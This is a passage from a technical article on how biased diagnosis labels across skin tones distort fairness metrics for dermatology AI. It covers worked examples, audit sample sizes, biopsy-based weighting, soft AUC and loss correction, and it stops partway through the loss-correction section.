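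Agreement with dermatologists does not show whether a model has learned their errors. Dolphin and Knowles (2026), in *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images*, compared three models with individual dermatologists on 78 cases from SCIN, a collection of photographs uploaded by the public. On the strictest measure, Gemini 3 Flash matched the top diagnosis of two other dermatologists 29.1% of the time, compared with 28.6% for the individual dermatologists. The models' stated confidence barely varied between cases that dermatologists found easy and those they found hard.

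None of these studies compared how often a model mentions redness on light and dark skin with the same disease. Researchers could do this by asking a model to describe the SkinCon photographs and calculating Li and colleagues' odds ratio from its descriptions. A ratio near 0.17 for erythema would suggest that the model either copies the annotators' pattern or has the same difficulty detecting redness. A ratio near 1 would be more encouraging, unless the model had recognised the disease and mentioned redness because it usually comes with that disease.

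## Why fairness metrics can miss biased labels

Developers usually look for bias by comparing a model's results across groups. A fairness metric specifies which results should match. Most of these metrics compare the model's answers with the recorded labels, so biased labels can hide a real difference between groups or create a false one.

### Three common metrics

$\hat{Y}$ is the model's output, and $\hat{Y}=1$ means the model flags the patient as ill. As before, $Y$ is the recorded label, $Z$ the true condition and $a$ the patient's group.

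| Metric | What must be equal across groups | Quantity to compare | Uses the label? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Share of patients flagged | $P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid a)$ | No |
| Equal opportunity | Sensitivity | $P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=1, a)$ | Yes |
| Equalized odds | Sensitivity and false positive rate | $P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=y, a)$ for $y=0$ and $y=1$ | Yes |

Equalized odds is the strictest of the three about errors. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) describes it as equal opportunity plus equal false positive rates. But an ill patient needs the model to find the disease, and the chance of that is $P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Z=1, a)$. A test set without a reference standard has only the label $Y$ to use in place of the true disease status $Z$.

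### Two models, one set of labels

Suppose a test set has 1,000 patients with light skin and 1,000 with dark skin, and 200 in each group truly have eczema. The labels identify 180 of the cases on light skin and 120 on dark skin, and never mark eczema where there is none. A developer tests two models, neither of which ever flags a healthy person:

- The *copying model* finds 90% of the labelled cases and none of the unlabelled ones.
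- The *independent model* finds 90% of all cases, whether or not the labels identified them.

| | Copying model, light / dark | Independent model, light / dark |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled cases found | 162 of 180 / 108 of 120 | 162 of 180 / 108 of 120 |
| Unlabelled cases found | 0 of 20 / 0 of 80 | 18 of 20 / 72 of 80 |
| Measured sensitivity | 0.90 / 0.90 | 0.90 / 0.90 |
| Measured false positive rate | 0% / 0% | 2.2% / 8.2% |
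| True sensitivity | 0.81 / 0.54 | 0.90 / 0.90 |
| Share of patients flagged | 16.2% / 10.8% | 18% / 18% |

The copying model satisfies equalized odds exactly, but it misses 92 of the 200 cases on dark skin and only 38 on light skin. The independent model works equally well for both groups but fails equalized odds. Its 72 apparent false alarms on dark skin are all patients who have eczema but were not labeled as having it. They are 8.2% of the 880 patients without a label, and this is the measured false positive rate.

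Equal opportunity cannot distinguish the models at all, because measured sensitivity is 0.90 everywhere.

If a developer tried to repair the independent model by raising its cut-off for dark skin until the measured false positive rates matched, the model would miss many more cases of disease on dark skin. Assuming the change removed the same proportion of labelled and unlabelled cases from those flagged, the model could flag only about 19 of the 80 unlabelled cases, so its true sensitivity on dark skin would fall from 90% to 24%.

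Demographic parity gives the right result for both models. It can be calculated without knowing who truly has the condition, which is why *Optimal Fair Aggregation of Crowdsourced Noisy Labels using Demographic Parity Constraints* (2026) uses it to combine the opinions of unreliable annotators. But it works here only because eczema is equally common in the two groups. If 20% of the light-skin group and 12% of the dark-skin group had eczema, a model that flagged 90% of cases in each group and no healthy patients would flag 18% and 10.8%, and would fail. A model can also pass by flagging the wrong people. For example, it could reach 18% in a dark-skin group of 1,000 by flagging 100 patients with eczema and 80 healthy ones.

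Jones and colleagues base the choice of fairness metric on the cause of the bias. If a model should preserve every difference in the data, they favour metrics such as equal opportunity. If some differences are unfair, they favour metrics such as demographic parity, because results on the biased training data may be misleading. Under an annotation disparity, where similar patients receive different labels, they warn that any evaluation is hard to interpret. To follow their advice, a developer therefore needs to know the cause of the bias before choosing a metric.

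### From measured rates to true rates

The general case needs four quantities for the model's behaviour within a group. Let $t_1$ be the share of ill patients with a positive label whom the model flags, and $t_0$ the share of ill patients without one. Let $h_1$ and $h_0$ be the same shares for healthy people with and without a (false) positive label. As before, $p$ is the true prevalence, $s$ the labels' sensitivity and $f$ their false positive rate. The true rates are

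$$\text{TPR} = s\,t_1 + (1-s)\,t_0, \qquad \text{FPR} = f\,h_1 + (1-f)\,h_0,$$

while a developer measures

$$\widetilde{\text{TPR}} = \frac{p\,s\,t_1 + (1-p)\,f\,h_1}{p\,s + (1-p)\,f}, \qquad \widetilde{\text{FPR}} = \frac{p\,(1-s)\,t_0 + (1-p)(1-f)\,h_0}{p\,(1-s) + (1-p)(1-f)}.$$

For each group, a test set gives three numbers: the share of positive labels and the two measured rates. The formulas have seven unknowns, so the measured rates alone cannot determine the true rates.

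With no false labels ($f=0$), measured sensitivity equals $t_1$, and patients whose disease the labels missed do not affect it. They affect only the measured false positive rate, because each one the model finds counts as a false positive. The next table keeps the labels from the example and varies the share of these patients that the model finds.

| Unlabelled cases found | True sensitivity, light / dark | True gap | Measured false positive rate, light / dark |
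|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.81 / 0.54 | 27 points | 0% / 0% |
| 30% | 0.84 / 0.66 | 18 points | 0.7% / 2.7% |
| 60% | 0.87 / 0.78 | 9 points | 1.5% / 5.5% |
| 90% | 0.90 / 0.90 | 0 points | 2.2% / 8.2% |

When a model misses the same cases as the labels, fairness metrics don't show the real gap in its performance between skin tones. As the model gets better at detecting those cases, it becomes fairer but looks less fair, because the metrics count its correct diagnoses as errors. The metrics can then show a gap where none exists.

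A model is more likely to share the omissions in its test labels if the same annotators labeled its training data. This is often the case in dermatology, and models trained on dermatologists' majority votes or on SkinCon's annotations reproduced patterns in those labels. A model trained on biopsy results and then tested against labels that a panel assigned from photos would behave more like the independent model.

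The photo panel for the DDI images shows how large the second kind of distortion could be. Its three dermatologists missed cancers and also called many benign lesions malignant. If a perfect model matched every biopsy result, scoring it against the panel would give:

| | Light skin | Dark skin |
|---|---|---|
| Lesions that the panel called malignant | 105 | 52 |
| Cancers among them | 41 | 19 |
| Perfect model's measured sensitivity | 39% | 37% |
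| Cancers among lesions that the panel called benign | 8 of 103 | 29 of 155 |
| Perfect model's measured false positive rate | 8% | 19% |

A developer would conclude that the model often missed cancer and raised false alarms on dark skin, even though it had made no errors.

Parikh and colleagues observed both distortions in an experiment with known errors. They shrank the reference outlines of facial parts for some of the women in a set of photographs, trained models to draw these outlines, and scored how much the models' outlines overlapped with the references. When half of the women's outlines were shrunk, the measured gap between men and women was 11.4 percentage points, while the true gap was 5.5. When three quarters were shrunk, the measured gap fell to 10.0, while the true gap rose to 17.0. They call this mismatch the "biased ruler" effect. With half of the outlines shrunk, the models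 probably still drew most of them at full size and so disagreed with the faulty references, but with three quarters shrunk, they learned to draw them too small.

On magnified skin images, Parikh and colleagues replaced the outlines for some darker-skinned patients with outlines from annotators who drew more loosely. The measured overlap barely changed as they replaced more of the outlines. The errors were in outlines rather than diagnoses, but the problem of judging a model by faulty references is the same.

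### What assumptions about the labels can add

Developers can still test how much a conclusion about fairness depends on the labels being right. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, developed a sensitivity analysis to do this for tools that predict reoffending. Those tools learn from arrests, which are an imperfect record of who committed an offence. In two criminal justice datasets, even small biases in the labels could cast doubt on a conclusion about fairness.

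In the eczema example, suppose a developer has the independent model's measured results and correctly assumes that the labels missed 20 cases on light skin and 80 on dark skin, but does not know which patients these are. The model flagged 18 unlabelled patients with light skin and 72 with dark skin, and any number of them, from none to all, could have eczema. Its true sensitivity is therefore between 81% and 90% on light skin, and between 54% and 90% on dark skin. The model could be anywhere from 36 percentage points worse on dark skin to nine points better.

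The range is reliable only if the assumption behind it is realistic. A developer who assumed the labels had missed just 20 cases in each group would conclude that sensitivity on dark skin was at least 77%. *The Fragility of Fairness* (2024), which reproduced Fogliato and colleagues' bounds with a more general method, warns that unrealistic assumptions can give a false sense of security.

### Forcing a model to satisfy a metric

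Some training methods require a model to satisfy a fairness metric. Wang and colleagues show that this requirement can make a model less accurate and less fair when the labels are wrong more often in one group. In one of their examples, each patient has one of four visible patterns. Group A has correct labels, and a quarter of group B's labels are wrong.

| Pattern | Truth in group A | Truth in group B | Best single rule | Best rule with equal measured sensitivity |
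|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 healthy | 300 healthy | Healthy | Healthy |
| 2 | 100 healthy | 100 ill | Healthy | Ill |
| 3 | 100 ill | 100 ill | Ill | Healthy |
| 4 | 100 ill | 100 ill | Ill | Ill |

Pattern 2 indicates disease only in group B. It might be a violet patch that is eczema on dark skin and a bruise on light skin. A model that used a separate rule for each group would make no errors. A single rule that follows the majority of the labels misses pattern 2 in group B, so its measured sensitivity is 100% in group A and 50% in group B.

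To equalise these figures, training swaps the answers for patterns 2 and 3. Measured sensitivity is now 50% in both groups, so the model appears fair. But its true sensitivity has fallen from 100% to 50% in group A and is still 67% in group B. The true gap has narrowed from 33 points to 17 only because the model now misses half of the cases in group A. The model previously flagged no healthy people in either group, but it now flags half of those in group A and still none in group B. Accuracy has fallen from 100% to 50% in group A, no better than chance, and is still 83% in group B.

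Wang and colleagues' first theorem describes a more extreme case, in which two groups are identical except that one has correct labels and the other has labels that are all equally likely to be wrong. In the second group, some people labelled positive are healthy, which pulls measured sensitivity down towards the false positive rate. A single rule can give equal measured sensitivity in both groups only if it flags healthy people as often as ill ones, which makes it useless.

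They tested this by flipping 30% of the women's labels in Adult, a census dataset used to predict income. Requiring equal sensitivity reduced accuracy from 92% to 88% for women and from 80% to 73% for men, whose labels had not been changed.

Another of their theorems gives the size of the hidden gap. If a model satisfies equalized odds on the recorded labels, and the labels miss a share $\epsilon$ of cases in one group and $\epsilon^*$ in the other, then the true gap in sensitivity is

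$$|\widetilde{\text{TPR}} - \widetilde{\text{FPR}}| \times |\epsilon - \epsilon^*|.$$

For the copying model, this correctly gives $0.90 \times |0.1 - 0.4| = 0.27$. A model that fitted the labels better would have a larger hidden gap, up to 30 points for one that found every labelled case. Wang and colleagues also prove that equalized odds on the recorded labels produces equal true sensitivity if the labels have the same error rates in both groups.

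Both results rest on a lemma that assumes the model's answer depends on the disease only through the label. This assumption holds for the copying model, but for the independent model the lemma gives a true sensitivity on dark skin of 0.57 instead of 0.90. The lemma also fails in the four-pattern example, where it gives 0.42 for group B instead of 0.67. Its formula is therefore reliable only for a model that misses the same cases as its labels. The broader warning does not depend on the lemma, because counting the cases in the four-pattern example shows the harm directly.

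In *A Sandbox Tool to Bias(Stress)-Test Fairness Algorithms*, Akpinar, Nagireddy and colleagues (2022) reach a similar conclusion from simulations in which they add known biases to clean data. They describe a hospital that uses the cost of a patient's past care as a stand-in for medical need. If minority patients had less access to care, the minority patients the model selects will be sicker than the other patients it selects, even if the model satisfies equalized odds. They also note that when one group's labels are less accurate, the best possible model may not satisfy equalized odds, in which case a method that enforces the metric cannot find it.

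Fairness metrics detect label bias much better when only the training labels are faulty. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) changed some of the disadvantaged group's positive training labels to negative. The model's sensitivity for that group fell clearly, and this reduced fairness considerably more than having too few examples from the group did. When a fifth of the group's positive labels were changed, leaving the group out of training gave a fairer model than including it. A developer whose test labels were also faulty might not have noticed any of this.

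### Performance gaps when a disease looks different

Even when the labels are correct, it can be unclear how to interpret a gap between groups in the share of cases a model finds. Suppose again that 200 of 1,000 patients in each group have eczema, and that every label is right. On light skin, 180 cases are unmistakable and 20 look exactly like 80 harmless rashes. On dark skin, 120 cases are unmistakable and 80 look exactly like 120 harmless rashes. In both groups, an ambiguous rash is more likely to be harmless than to be eczema, so the most accurate model classifies all ambiguous rashes as harmless. It finds 90% of eczema cases on light skin and 60% on dark skin.

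Jones and colleagues argue from such situations that a performance gap alone is unlikely to be a meaningful measure of algorithmic bias. When a disease looks different across groups, it may not be equally predictable in all of them. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) support this with a formal analysis in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*. They find that when presentation differs, even a model that makes the best possible use of its inputs need not have equal error rates. In the example, a developer could close the gap by missing 60 more cases on light skin, which would help nobody, or by flagging every ambiguous rash on dark skin, which would cause 120 false alarms.

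The argument is correct about what a gap proves, but it doesn't justify leaving the gap out of a report. A sensitivity of 60% means that the model will miss 80 of every 200 patients with dark skin who have eczema, whatever the cause. A clinic needs that figure to decide whether to use the model and when to order other tests. Even the best possible model is also limited by the input it receives. If a second photograph or a question about itching would separate the 80 cases from the 120 harmless rashes, the gap is avoidable, but nobody will look for a remedy unless the gap is reported.

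Pfohl and colleagues do not recommend dropping group comparisons either. They suggest adding a controlled comparison, which adjusts for a factor that differs between the groups. For a control variable $V$, such as the type of cancer, the developer reweights the whole test population until it has the same mix of $V$ as group $a$. The quantity of interest is

$$T_a = \mathbb{E}[m \mid a] - M_a,$$

where $m$ is the performance measure and $M_a$ its average in the reweighted population. For example, suppose a model finds 90% of common cancers and 30% of uncommon ones at every skin tone. On the DDI images it would find about 81% of the cancers on light skin and 50% on dark skin, where two thirds of the cancers are uncommon. $T_a$ would be zero in both groups, so the mix of cancers would explain the whole gap.

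Adjusting for the mix of diseases can also hide a real problem with the model. Pfohl and colleagues caution that the method may not distinguish a disease that is inherently hard to recognise from a model that is poor at recognising it. In the DDI example, the model might have learned from too few uncommon cancers, and the 50% would still be a serious problem for patients with dark skin. The analysis also assumes unbiased observations, so the adjustment would not correct a photo panel's errors.

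Better results on dark skin also need careful interpretation. Shah and colleagues trained a model to distinguish malignant from benign growths, using equal numbers of images from three skin-tone groups. Its area under the curve was 0.83 for the lightest group (types I–II) and 0.93 for the darkest (types V–VI). The dark-skin images may have shown easier cases, and many of the labels came from atlas captions, so the result does not show that growths are generally easier to classify on dark skin.

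*Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (Barocas, Krones and colleagues, 2021) argues that evaluators should document the choices that shape their results for each group. In dermatology, those choices include where the labels came from and which diseases the test set contains. A performance gap between skin tones can look the same in a table whether the labels came from biopsies or from a panel judging photos, but only a gap measured against biopsies is good evidence about missed disease.

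### The dispute over chest X-rays

A similar dispute arose over AI that reads chest X-rays. In 2021, Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues reported that such models underdiagnosed patients from under-served groups. Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker replied in 2022 that biases in the datasets make underdiagnosis harder to investigate.

Large chest X-ray collections often take their labels from software that reads radiologists' reports. Jones and colleagues imagine software that labels Spanish reports less accurately than English ones. If it often missed a disease in the Spanish reports and the models learned to miss the same cases, underdiagnosis would be worse than measured. If it instead added diseases that the patients did not have, a model that correctly called those patients healthy would appear to underdiagnose them.

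The criticism therefore weakens the evidence for underdiagnosis but does not show that the models were fair. Settling the question would require independently checked labels for every group.

### The SkinGPT-4 evaluation

Some of these problems affect a recent evaluation in dermatology. *Adapting Large Language Models to Mitigate Skin Tone Biases in Clinical Dermatology* tested SkinGPT-4, a model that discusses pictures of skin, on photographs from SCIN, a dataset whose diagnoses come from dermatologists looking at the images. The researchers also trained new classifiers from SkinGPT-4's components. They reported "demographic parity" for both, but defined it as the difference between groups in the percentage of correct diagnoses. Unlike demographic parity in the usual sense, this accuracy gap depends on someone deciding which diagnoses are correct.

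The reported values are also hard to reconcile. SkinGPT-4 has an average parity of 0.10 in one part of the paper and 0.531 in another. The best new classifier scores 0.83 on skin types I and II, 0.76 on type III, 0.89 on type IV and 0.90 on types V and VI. The researchers take these scores as a sign of robust fairness, but if parity were a difference between groups, 0.90 would be a very large gap. The scores may instead be the share of correct answers for each skin type. In that case, the classifier agreed with the labels more often on types IV–VI than on types I–III.

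Dermatologists judged SkinGPT-4's answers, though the paper mentions a single dermatologist in some places and three in another. Diagnostic accuracy differed by 10 percentage points between the lightest and darkest skin. With 300 cases spread evenly over six skin types, each type would have only 50, and the margin of error on that difference could be about 20 percentage points either way. The result is therefore consistent with a real 10-point gap or with no gap.

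A larger sample would narrow the margin of error without making the labels more accurate. A dermatologist who expected eczema to be red might reject a correct answer of "eczema" on dark skin, which would make the model look worse there than it is. The new classifiers could look better than they are, because they trained on SCIN and may have learned the same dermatologists' mistakes. High agreement with the labels on dark skin could then hide missed disease, as it does for the copying model.

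Picking diseases with equal representation across skin tones doesn't remove the problem either, because the researchers could balance only the recorded diagnoses. If SCIN's dermatologists had mistaken some psoriasis on dark skin for eczema, some cases labeled eczema in the sample would actually be psoriasis. At best, the parity figures measure how evenly the models agree across skin tones with dermatologists working from photographs.

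Newer tests can have the same weakness. *DermoGPT* (Ru, Yan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark with 654 multiple-choice questions for comparing skin types, scored by accuracy. Errors in the benchmark's answer key would make differences in accuracy less informative.

### Errors in recorded skin tone

Fairness metrics also depend on the group recorded for each patient, which can be wrong. The Fitzpatrick scale classifies skin by how it reacts to sunlight, so two people with the same skin colour can have different Fitzpatrick types, and a patient's type stays the same when their skin tans.

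Skin type estimated from a picture often differs from the type recorded in the clinic. Weir and colleagues asked users of a medical labelling app to judge skin type from magnified images of lesions. In 55.8% of cases, the majority answer matched the type that a dermatologist had assigned from the patient's account of burning and tanning. The match was best for type VI (79.6%) and worst for type IV (36.1%). Many errors were probably between neighbouring types, so far fewer patients would have moved between broad groups such as I–II and V–VI.

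Lighting can also distort ratings on the Monk scale. The same rater judged patients' skin in person and, at least four weeks later, in photographs. Under white light, the ratings from photographs averaged 0.7 shades lighter than those given in person. Weir and colleagues also cite evidence that ratings vary with the rater's race, the region where the rater lives, and the race of the person in the picture.

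Random errors of this kind make a gap look smaller. Suppose that a share $a$ of the people recorded as having light skin actually have dark skin, and a share $b$ of those recorded as having dark skin actually have light skin. If the model's true sensitivity is $r_L$ on light skin and $r_D$ on dark skin, the recorded groups have sensitivities of

$$(1-a)\,r_L + a\,r_D \qquad \text{and} \qquad (1-b)\,r_D + b\,r_L.$$

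Subtracting the second from the first gives

$$(1-a-b)(r_L - r_D).$$

With $a=0.1$ and $b=0.2$, a true gap of 27 percentage points shrinks to about 19. If $a+b$ reached 1, the gap would vanish, and above 1 it would reverse.

The formula assumes that patients recorded under the wrong skin tone are as easy for the model to identify as others with their true skin tone. Bad photographs can violate this assumption. Suppose each group has 100 ill patients and the model finds 80 of them. Ten of the light-skin photographs are underexposed, and the model misses all ten. If raters record those ten patients as having dark skin, the model appears to find 80 of 90 cases on light skin (89%) and 80 of 110 on dark skin (73%), a 16-point gap caused by the recording error.

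Errors in the records of which group each patient belongs to also interfere with attempts to repair a model. *Beyond Aggregate Calibration* (2026) cites a 2020 result by Awasthi and colleagues that adjusting a model's answers to satisfy equalized odds quickly becomes less effective when these records are noisy.

Broad skin tone groups can hide differences even when every record is correct. Weir and colleagues ran a melanoma classifier on 587 lesions that they presumed benign because doctors had already biopsied any suspicious ones. The classifier's risk scores differed more between distant shades on the Monk scale than between distant Fitzpatrick types, and were highest for Monk shades 8 and 9. This suggests that the classifier would raise more false alarms on very dark skin, although only 38 of the lesions were on skin of those two shades.

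Shah and colleagues found that how skin types are grouped matters in training too. A model trained only on types I–II had an area under the curve of 0.87 on those types. Training on the same number of images drawn from types I–IV lowered this to 0.84. They could not test finer divisions of dark skin because the DDI images they used combine types V and VI into one group.

*Mitigating Individual Skin Tone Bias in Skin Lesion Classification through Distribution-Aware Reweighting* (Paxton, Dehghani and colleagues, 2025) treats skin tone as a continuous quantity instead of dividing it into groups. The method calculates the individual typology angle, a measure of skin tone, from the healthy skin in each magnified image and gives rarer tones more weight in training. A continuous scale can reveal differences that a few broad categories would average out. But Weir and colleagues found almost no agreement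 between angles calculated from such images and those measured on the skin with an instrument (intraclass correlations of 0.00 to 0.19). A scale calculated from images can therefore record differences in lighting and camera settings as differences in skin tone.

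## Finding and correcting biased labels

If developers knew how often labels were wrong at each skin tone, they could allow for the errors when training a model and interpreting its fairness metrics. They can't determine these error rates from the dataset alone, so they need an audit, in which reviewers check the labels on a random sample of images from each skin-tone group against a better reference standard, such as biopsy results.

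### How many cases an audit needs

An audit that compares the labels' sensitivity on light and dark skin needs enough people in each group who truly have the disease. If the two sensitivities are $s_1$ and $s_2$, the number of true cases needed per group is approximately

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[\,s_1(1-s_1)+s_2(1-s_2)\,]}{(s_1-s_2)^2}.$$

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the audit an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (its power).

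| Sensitivity of labels, light / dark | True cases needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 0.84 / 0.40 | 16 |
| 0.72 / 0.59 | 206 |
| 0.80 / 0.75 | 1,090 |

The first two rows show the conflicting results that the DDI preprint gives for its panel of three dermatologists. DDI has 49 cancers on light skin and 48 on dark skin, which is easily enough to detect the gap in the first row but gives only about 27% power to detect the gap in the second.

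Reviewers must check many more photographs than the number of cases they need to find. If one photograph in ten shows the disease, they must check about 2,060 in each group to find 206 cases. Fitzpatrick17k has only about 2,200 photographs of dark skin, spread over more than 100 diseases.

Developers can save work by sampling separately from images with and without a label, but they must then weight the results. Suppose a dataset has 10,000 photographs of rashes on dark skin, of which 1,200 have the label "eczema". Reviewers check 300 photographs with the label and find eczema in 285, then check 300 without the label and find it in 27. Each photograph checked with the label represents four in the dataset, and each one checked without it represents about 29. After weighting, an estimated 1,140 of about 1,932 eczema cases have the label, or 59%. Without weighting, the estimate would be 285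 of 312, or 91%. Most of the uncertainty in the weighted estimate comes from the 27 missed cases, and allowing for it gives a range of roughly 51% to 69%.

Some audits start with suspicious labels instead of a random sample. In the 2023 check by Gröger and colleagues, experts went down each list of images ranked by software until they had seen 58 in a row without a problem. If 5% of the images at that point had problems, a run of 58 without one would occur only about 5% of the time.

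This method finds errors with little effort, but it is a weak check on the labels of a small group. If a tenth of the images show dark skin, a run of 58 will include about six of them. Even if a fifth of the labels on dark skin were wrong, all six would be right about 26% of the time. The software also ranks a label as suspicious when the image resembles images with other labels more than those with its own. A mistake that annotators make on every similar image could therefore rank far down the list.

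### When doctors chose whom to biopsy

Often the only reference standard available is the set of biopsies that doctors happened to order. Developers can correct for the doctors' choices by giving each biopsied lesion a weight of $1/v_i$, where $v_i$ is the probability that a doctor would biopsy a lesion like it. With $Y_i$ for the label and $Z_i$ for the biopsy result (1 for cancer and 0 otherwise), the labels' estimated sensitivity is

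$$\hat{s} = \frac{\sum_i Y_i Z_i / v_i}{\sum_i Z_i / v_i},$$

where the sums run over the biopsied lesions. For example, suppose doctors judge 1,000 lesions on dark skin by eye, and their judgement becomes the label:

| Doctor's judgement | Lesions | Biopsies | Cancers found | Weight | Estimated cancers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious | 200 | 160 | 40 | 1.25 | 50 |
| Harmless | 800 | 40 | 2 | 20 | 40 |

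Among the biopsied lesions, the doctors called 40 of the 42 cancers suspicious, a sensitivity of 95%. The weighted estimate of sensitivity is 50 of 90, or 56%.

That estimate is fragile because it depends on two cancers. A third cancer among the harmless-looking lesions would have lowered it to 45%. The method also assumes that the 40 harmless-looking lesions that doctors biopsied were typical of the 800. If doctors chose them because the patient was worried or the lesion felt hard, and nobody recorded this, the weights would inflate the estimated number of missed cancers. Developers should also estimate $v_i$ separately for each skin tone, since doctors' biopsy choices differ by skin tone.

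Weighting can't account for lesions that had no chance of a biopsy. Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center has published 603 images from a study of a melanoma algorithm in which doctors biopsied every lesion, so there was no verification bias within the study. But only patients who had already agreed to a biopsy to exclude melanoma could take part, so the images can't be used to estimate how many melanomas doctors had dismissed earlier. For that, researchers would have to re-examine a random sample of the lesions that doctors left alone, perhaps several months later, since removing harmless-looking skin for an audit would be hard to justify.

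### Reference standards for rashes

Doctors do not biopsy most cases of eczema, and a biopsy often can't separate eczema from a contact allergy anyway. An audit of inflammatory disease needs other evidence:

| Reference | What it adds | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Examination in person | Touch, better light, the whole body and the patient's history | The examiner may overlook the same faint redness as the annotator |
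| Follow-up | A rash may develop clearer signs, and a lymphoma mistaken for eczema will persist | Patients who do not return drop out of the audit |
| Response to treatment | Ringworm should clear with an antifungal cream, and eczema should not | Steroid creams improve both eczema and psoriasis, and some rashes clear by themselves |
| Laboratory test | Can confirm a fungus or an infection such as Lyme disease | Does not exist for many rashes |

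If the reference diagnoses miss some of the same cases as the labels, the audit will make the labels look better than they are. Suppose that 100 people with dark skin and 100 with light skin have eczema. On dark skin, the photo labels are correct for 60 people, and an examiner diagnoses 80, including those 60. The labels' measured sensitivity is therefore 60 out of 80, or 75%. On light skin, the labels are correct for 85 people and the examiner diagnoses 95, including those 85, which gives 89%. The measured gap is 14 percentage points, but the true gap is 25. A second source of evidence that doesn't depend on colour, such as follow-up, is therefore particularly useful on dark skin. Reviewers should also work without seeing the original label and use the same procedure for every skin tone.

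Even biopsy is an imperfect reference. In a study of 60 melanoma cases at three Spanish hospitals, agreement on the tissue diagnosis had a Cohen's kappa of about 0.5, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance (cited in Lionetti, Gröger and colleagues, 2025, *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations*).

### Instructions, annotators and patient history

Better labelling at the start could prevent some of the errors later found in audits. Erythema on dark skin is often violet or dusky, so an annotator who must tick "redness" or leave it blank has no good option for a violet plaque. Li and colleagues found that annotators marked redness far less often on dark skin in SkinCon. They recommend that annotation guidelines describe colour signs as they look on dark skin, following the British Association of Dermatologists' 2021 guidance on describing erythema in skin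 of colour.

Changing the instructions is easy and sensible, but Li and colleagues propose it without testing it. A test would need to count new errors as well as corrected ones. If annotators start to mark every violet or brown patch as erythema, they will find more active eczema but also mislabel the dark marks that healed eczema leaves. Researchers could give one group of annotators the old instructions and another group the new ones, show both groups the same photographs, and compare their labels with the findings of in-person examinations. New instructions can't help if the photograph doesn't show the sign.

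Annotators who regularly treat dark skin should recognize less familiar forms of disease on it, such as follicular eczema, but the evidence that experience improves labels is mixed. In Groh and colleagues' 2024 experiment, primary-care physicians who saw mostly white patients had a larger gap in accuracy between light and dark skin. In Shammoon and colleagues' quiz, contact with non-white patients made no clear difference. Experience with one population can also lead doctors to overdiagnose a disease in another, as with ringworm of the scalp.

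A patient's clinical history can give annotators information that the photograph lacks. An annotator who knows that a rash itches, has lasted ten years and began in infancy has good reason to consider eczema whatever its colour. Developers should probably remove any earlier doctor's diagnosis from the history, because annotators may repeat it. The history can also be less complete, and therefore less useful, for patients who had short appointments or needed an interpreter.

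Collecting images where most people have dark skin addresses a different part of the problem, because clinicians there have no reason to treat dark skin as the exception. The PASSION project, for example, gathered 4,901 photographs of 1,653 patients in sub-Saharan Africa, covering eczema, fungal infections, scabies and impetigo (a bacterial infection). But Africa has fewer than one dermatologist per million people, according to the project, so second opinions and biopsies will often be hard to get. In the Brazilian collection from Pernambuco, dermatologists who saw the patients provided the labels, but these are preliminary diagnoses.

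Such collections can create a new bias when developers combine them with older ones. If most of the dark-skin images come from an African clinic and most of the light-skin images come from a European atlas, the two groups' labels will probably have different error rates. A model could then learn differences between the clinic and the atlas as if they were differences between skin tones.

### Keeping disagreement in the labels

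When annotators disagree, developers can record the share who chose each answer instead of only the majority's choice. Lionetti and colleagues recommend a version of the area under the curve that uses these shares directly. If a model ranks the images from most to least suspicious, and $p_i$ is the share of experts who call image $i$ positive, the measure is

$$\text{soft AUC} = \frac{\sum_i \sum_{j<i} (1-p_i)\,p_j}{\left(\sum_i p_i\right)\left(\sum_i (1-p_i)\right)}.$$

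If all ten dermatologists on a panel call one lesion malignant, six call a second malignant and none call a third malignant, the majority vote labels the first two malignant. As long as a model ranks the third lesion last, its ordinary area under the curve is a perfect 1, whichever of the other two it ranks higher. The soft version is 0.89 if the model ranks the first lesion above the second, and 0.71 if it ranks the second above the first.

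Lionetti and colleagues compared four image models on three medical datasets, one of which contained student ratings of skin lesions for asymmetry, border and colour. Switching to soft measures often changed which model ranked best, and it made the rankings more stable when the researchers resampled the annotations. It also changed the rankings of software that looks for labelling errors, with one method falling from second place to near the bottom on the audited captions of Fitzpatrick17k. Lionetti and colleagues urge developers to release every annotator's answer, partly so that others can check whether disagreement is more common in some demographic groups.

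Disagreement among experts can also hide a weak model. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows that if a given share of experts agree with the majority on each image, another expert will match the majority label about that often. Suppose the share is 90% on light skin and 60% on dark skin. An expert would then score about 90% on light skin and 60% on dark skin, while someone guessing at random between two answers would score about 50% on both. The expert's lead over the guesser would shrink from about 40 points to 10, so on dark skin a poor model could appear almost as good as a dermatologist.

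Elangovan and colleagues found this pattern in chest X-rays. When five radiologists all agreed on whether an image showed a medical device such as a tube, other radiologists had an F1 score (which combines sensitivity with the share of positive answers that are right) of 0.98. When the five split three to two, the others scored 0.72. Four AI models scored around 0.76, so they appeared to beat the radiologists only on the disputed images. Elangovan and colleagues recommend reporting results separately for each level of agreement. In dermatology, this would be most useful if developers also separated the results by skin tone, but few datasets have enough images of dark skin to do both.

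None of this reveals a mistake that every annotator makes. Stutz and colleagues' method of scoring models against many plausible labels has the same limit.

### Correcting the training loss

If an audit shows how often the labels are wrong, developers can change the loss function to compensate. A method by Natarajan and colleagues, which Wang and colleagues extend to groups, replaces the ordinary loss with one that has the right average despite the errors. As before, let $m$ be the share of true cases that the labels miss and $w$ the share of people without the disease whom the labels wrongly mark as having it. Let $\ell_1$ be the loss if the correct answer is "disease" and $\ell_0$ the loss if it is "no disease". The corrected losses for the two labels are

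$$\tilde{\ell}_1 = \frac{(1-w)\,\ell_1 - m\,\ell_0}{1-m-w}, \qquad \tilde{\ell}_0 = \frac{(1-m)\,\ell_0 - w\,\ell_1}{1-m-w}.$$

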